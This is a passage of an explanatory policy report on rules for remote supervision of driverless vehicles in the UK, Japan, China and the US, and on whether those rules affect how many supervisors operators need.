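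The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators of journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving. The operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Ministers must set the detailed requirements in regulations, which could still include a ratio, a response deadline or a staffing duty. The government planned to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027.

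Japan has allowed driverless services since April 2023 if a supervisor is on board or works at a remote device that shows video and sound from the vehicle. The national law sets no ratio, but a rule that requires supervisors to watch vehicles would in practice mean fewer vehicles per supervisor than one that lets them wait for requests.

International vehicle rules regulate how well the vehicle drives. In June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles. According to 人民网's *水平不能低于“老司机”？* (2026), China, the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan led the drafting. China followed in August with a mandatory standard that takes effect on 1 July 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that the standard requires vehicles to be at least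 as safe as a competent, attentive human driver and specifies when and how they must make a safe stop. Such rules could reduce the need for supervisors or make waiting for one less dangerous, but they do not ensure that enough people are on duty.

### The United States government

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found in March 2026 that no federal standard governs remote assistance. In its announcement of the report, the office promised a bill on where supervisors work, their qualifications, network latency and reporting, but did not mention a ratio (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Of these, reporting would help most with staffing, if it covered how often vehicles request help and how long each request takes. Limits on location and latency would barely change the number of supervisors a company needs, because network delay is a tiny part of handling time.

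Markey also asked NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate how companies use remote staff. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that the agency later wrote to developers, on 8 July, about "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders". NHTSA told them to make fixing the problem a priority and said it would use its enforcement powers against those that did not. In September, the Department of Transportation published a national strategy that creates no binding duties but announces work on performance standards for automated driving.

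In August, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill that would require a 24-hour emergency hotline and give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how vehicles support emergency workers. Legal 500 considers the bill unlikely to advance in this Congress. Like California's 30-second rule, the bill deals with people who call about a vehicle.

A separate proposal, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in January, would make companies report the miles their vehicles drive and their unplanned stops. Regulators could then calculate each company's unplanned stops per mile, but not how many supervisors it needs, because the figures would not include vehicles that get advice and keep moving.
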